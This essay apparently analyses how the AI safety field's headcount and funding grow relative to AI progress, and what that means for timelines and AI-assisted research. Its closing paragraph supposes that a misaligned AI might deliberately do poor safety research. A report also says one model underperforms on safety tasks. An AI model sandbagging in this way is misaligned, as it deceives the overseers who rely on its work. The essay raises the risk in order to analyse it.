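The burst of new organisations in 2021 and 2022 suggests that growth follows AI progress, because it came soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first convinced many people of the technology's potential. Anthropic, which builds such models, accounts for more than a third of the FTEs at organisations that opened in 2021. But some of the money in 2022 came from the FTX Future Fund, whose wealth was unrelated to language models.

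The 2023 essay that cited McAleese's 28% growth rate as a reason to slow down gave a mixed answer. Its author guessed that most growth came from new research jobs and university recruitment. The jobs depended on having useful experiments to do, which GPT-3 may have made possible, and funders may have hesitated to expand organisations before then. The author doubted that further AI progress after that had much effect on the number of jobs.

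The author thought student recruitment, by contrast, still depended on how close AGI seemed and on the supply of practical problems to work on. Organisers at Harvard and MIT had found that interesting technical puzzles drew in more students than appeals to do good. If the essay is right, AI progress keeps increasing the number of people who want to join the field but has little effect on how fast the number of jobs grows.

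### Money follows AI companies

Grants did not respond quickly to AI progress. Open Philanthropy's AI giving stalled in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and rose sharply only in 2024. The rise could be a response delayed by a year or two, or a recovery from the collapse of FTX and a general fall in technology shares.

Funding is now linked more directly to AI progress, because much of the potential new money is in AI company shares. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this money depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen suspected that the existing donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also had much of their wealth tied to AI.

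Chen asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One relayed a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be far less valuable if one happened.

A slowdown in AI progress could give the field more years but less money to spend in each. An exponential curve fitted to past grants and extended to a later arrival date doesn't account for this possible effect on funding.

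### The surge in concern in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention, and said AI company leaders added to it by calling for a slowdown. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported that Coxon's post had over 170 million views. The pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

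This was a large shock to interest in AI safety, and it should eventually show how far hiring follows interest. No figures for hiring or donations since September seem to isolate its effect yet. In October, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well, but that is a rough figure for a broad group, like the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours gives.

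Reports from employers suggest that they lacked suitable applicants rather than interest. They wanted people who already understood the field and could direct their own work. In late November, *It's still up to us in 2027*, a recruitment appeal by Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, said that many safety organisations couldn't grow as fast as they needed to because they couldn't find the right people, even though substantial funding was available for good projects.

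Training programmes were turning away most applicants before the surge began. MATS had about 2,200 people in its selection process for summer 2026 and about 120 places, or about 18 people for each place. Doubling the number of applicants would not have produced more fellows unless the programme also expanded. MATS reported 527 alumni in spring 2026 and 631 by August, an increase of about one cohort.

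Even experienced people need time to switch to AI safety. Rodriguez cites an example from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on short timelines, in which learning the field and finding a role takes three months. Someone with a year left would have nine useful months, and would lose a ninth of them by waiting a month to begin.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, had argued before the surge that a movement must build capacity before a window of opportunity opens. It had organised a 300-person protest in London, but its funding was due to run out in October 2026, the month after Coxon resigned.

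This evidence favours a mixed model, in which interest and money follow AI progress, while the supply of mentors, managers and trained researchers grows more slowly and depends on work done in earlier years. Under this model, the loss in technical headcount from an early arrival is closer to the calendar figure of 1,570 FTE-years than to 1,010.

A new count could test whether growth follows the calendar or AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If hiring depended entirely on AI progress, that speedup would raise annual growth from 21% to 44%, and 604 FTEs would grow to about 870 in a year instead of 731. An estimate that includes other companies' models puts the speedup at only 1.4 times, which would give about 790 FTEs. Past counts were too inaccurate to distinguish 731 from 790.

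### Trading time now for time during takeoff

The argument for building AI sooner also depends on whether growth in the safety field follows the calendar or AI progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Johnston's reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, begins with the claim that a slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer, because researchers can use one generation of AI to make the next one safe, and governments have time to react.

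It then argues that such a takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. In 2023, when it was written, there were few leading companies, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI is risky, so they might be able to coordinate. The hardware overhang also seemed smaller than it would be later. Hadshar and Johnston granted that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still.

Time during takeoff must also be worth more than time before it. During that time, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, regulators could respond to something concrete, and the public could adapt to AI by using it. A forum commenter pointed out that losing one year now to gain half a year later breaks even if the later time is worth twice as much per year.

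The half-year figure matches a reader's reply to Hadshar and Johnston about pausing AI. The reader guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to AI progress. If a six-month pause stops work on algorithms while hardware keeps improving, the new hardware adds three months' worth of progress as soon as the pause ends. The pause therefore gains six months now and loses three later, and speeding up does the reverse. If hardware provides a share $s$ of progress, later time must be worth $1/s$ times as much for speeding up to break even, or three times as much when the share is one third.

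More people will probably be working on safety later, so growth in headcount could account for part of the factor of two. The table shows how long that growth would take, starting from 604 FTEs.

| Curve | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Exponential, 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Exponential, 21% a year | 3.6 years |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,240 | about 11 years |
| Straight line, 38 more people a year | 16 years |
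| No growth | never |

These times are long compared with some current forecasts. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027 and suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. By then, growth of 21% a year would have made the field only about a quarter larger. In *AI #194*, thezvi agrees that 2027 could be decisive but warns readers to prepare also for a fairly normal world in 2029.

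If growth follows the calendar, even doubling in time would not be enough. Suppose the original path has four ordinary years, 2026 to 2029, followed by a one-year takeoff, while the faster path has three ordinary years followed by a takeoff of a year and a half. The faster path ends six months sooner, in the middle of 2030.

If headcount depends only on AI, with 600 people in ordinary years and 1,200 during takeoff, both paths total 3,600 FTE-years and the trade breaks even. If headcount follows the calendar, both paths have the same headcount on any given date, but the faster path ends six months earlier and loses about 780 FTE-years at 21% growth.

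The faster path can still be better under calendar growth if each person's work is more useful during takeoff. Let $v$ be the value of an FTE-year during takeoff relative to an ordinary one. Using the headcounts from the first table, the two paths are equal when

$$3980 + 1567v = 2685 + 2078v$$

which gives $v \approx 2.5$. So calendar-driven growth raises the required factor from 2 to 2.5, because the ordinary year that the faster path gives up is 2029, when the field is already large. The usual intuition that a growing field makes later time more valuable supports the trade only to the extent that AI progress causes the growth.

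A factor of 2.5 might be easy to reach. One reader of Hadshar and Johnston's post thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, since the field had seemed stuck before language models improved. The commenter who gave the break-even rule thought most safety work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. Both are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the usefulness of each person's work matters far more to this trade than headcount does.

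### Whether anyone can make the trade

The first reply to the post was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have much more control over when AI arrives than over how fast it improves afterwards, so a company could make AI arrive years earlier without getting a slower takeoff in return. Hadshar and Johnston largely accepted this.

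The reader who raised the objection still favoured acceleration, and gave a made-up example with two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. The difference comes from the jump to 50%, for which the reader gave no evidence.

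Others disputed the premise that waiting creates an overhang. One reader argued that chipmaking relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so slowing hardware progress might be easier to coordinate than slowing software progress. A slow takeoff also has drawbacks, since it gives rival companies more time to race and more commercial reasons to release unsafe models.

Moving fast now is also useful only if developers slow down later. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is the coordination hoped for in the 2023 argument. But Understanding AI predicted that nobody would force the companies to change course within the next few months, and some leaders were willing to slow down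 mainly if their rivals did too.

### Which timeline to prepare for

Donors and researchers can choose which AI arrival date to prepare for, though they usually can't change the date itself. In January 2026, Forethought compared three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It used "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a given strategy under each date, leaving aside how likely that date was.

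Resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6.0 between 2027 and 2035 if they grew by 10–25% a year, the rate Forethought reports for the effective altruism community. However, governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, so each extra dollar or researcher might achieve less.

Forethought also asked how much the future would be worth if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Its two authors separately estimated the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power, and multiplied those chances together.

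| Automated AI research by | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The absolute values differ by a factor of three to five, but both authors rated 2035 highest, 29% and 54% above 2027. By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The authors warned that they could have ranked 2027 first if they had done the same exercise on another day.

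They thought experienced researchers and policy workers who could start immediately probably met that bar and should focus on the shorter timeline. They favoured dates closer to 2035 for funders. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years because new projects and staff need time to become useful.

The note treats only some growth as following the calendar. In its 2027 case, which resembles the situation in autumn 2026, the safety community is already rich from investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money in time. The 10–25% range is therefore a poor guide to money on short timelines, though it may be reasonable for the capacity to use that money.

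The authors tentatively favoured even longer timelines, such as 2045, for efforts to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover. Such work is useful only if humanity avoids takeover, which they thought was more likely on longer timelines.

### When AI systems do the research

Forethought noted that once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can get more of that work done without hiring, by paying for as many equally skilled copies as the available computing power allows. A field of 600 people could then do the work of several thousand.

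*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways AI could contribute to research. In the additive model, total output is human work plus AI work. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and check the AI's research, so better human understanding makes all of the AI's work more useful.

The growth curve matters much less if AI's work is added to people's work than if AI multiplies each person's output. Suppose AI contributes the equivalent of 5,000 FTEs in 2028. Under the additive model, a field that has grown 21% a year since 2025 does only 8% more work that year than one that has stayed at 604 FTEs. If AI instead multiplies each person's output by eight, the growing field does 77% more, the same advantage it would have without AI.

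One reader doubted that human supervision would limit research for long and recommended working on ways to oversee powerful models safely. Another reader had found language models useful only for questions that the reader could almost answer already, because they needed to recognise the wrong answers. This experience fits the multiplicative model, at least for the AI available then.

Measurements of how much AI helps vary widely. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less. Developers kept some tasks out of the later experiment, and some developers did not take part at all, so the true gain could be much larger.

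Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) used several economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's whole output. In all of them, output more than doubled if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an eleven-week investigation with access to internal data. METR estimated that AI R&D at Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its previous pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have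 raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The Indian Express reported that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive with it, but models were not improving nearly twelve times as fast. The self-reports may be inflated, and research also needs computing power, which a faster researcher doesn't create. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

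These figures describe AI development in general, and safety research may gain less. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scored ten research areas from 1 to 10 on how readily AI could speed them up, using seven weighted factors. Safety areas averaged 5.21 and capabilities areas 6.45. Individual scores ranged from 4.04 for theoretical alignment work to 7.35 for building tools and workflows for AI agents.

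Almost all of the gap comes from one factor, how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Without it, the averages are 5.94 and 6.02. Clearer tests of success could therefore help safety research catch up. The scores are only a rough guide, because they combine the author's judgments with ratings from AI models after about a week's work. A commenter thought the scores underrated safety, because improving AI that can work for months may require very long tests, while much alignment research could still be done in short tasks. In November, though, thezvi reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

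Even a modest boost to each person's output from AI can change the value of the last year. Let $N$ be the number of people and $m$ each person's output relative to 2025, so the work done in a year is $mN$. If $N$ stays flat and $m$ rises by 21% a year, total work grows as fast as it would if $N$ rose by 21% a year with no help from AI.

The next table shows how much one more year adds to cumulative effort if the field stays at 604 FTEs and transformative AI is due at the end of 2027. It uses the earlier total of 3,340 FTE-years up to 2025.

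| Yearly rise in output per person | AI keeps improving for an extra year | Pause just before arrival | Slower AI progress from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 21% | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| 50% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| 100% | 69% | 35% | 18% |

In the first column, the multiplier follows the calendar, like the other trends. This column applies if transformative AI is harder to build than expected, so that AI improves for another year without reaching it. In the other two columns, AI reaches the same level as before, but later. A pause gives researchers a full extra year with the best assistants available before transformative AI arrives. With slower progress, researchers spend some of the extra time with weaker assistants, so it adds about half as much as a pause when output per person doubles every year.

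If nobody joined the field after 2025, a pause in the bottom row would add the equivalent of about 2,400 FTE-years at 2025 productivity, four times what the same people could do without AI. This gain would require researchers to be able to trust the AI's work. A misaligned AI system might do poor safety research on purpose, and would have the most reason to do so in the year when the field relied on it most.
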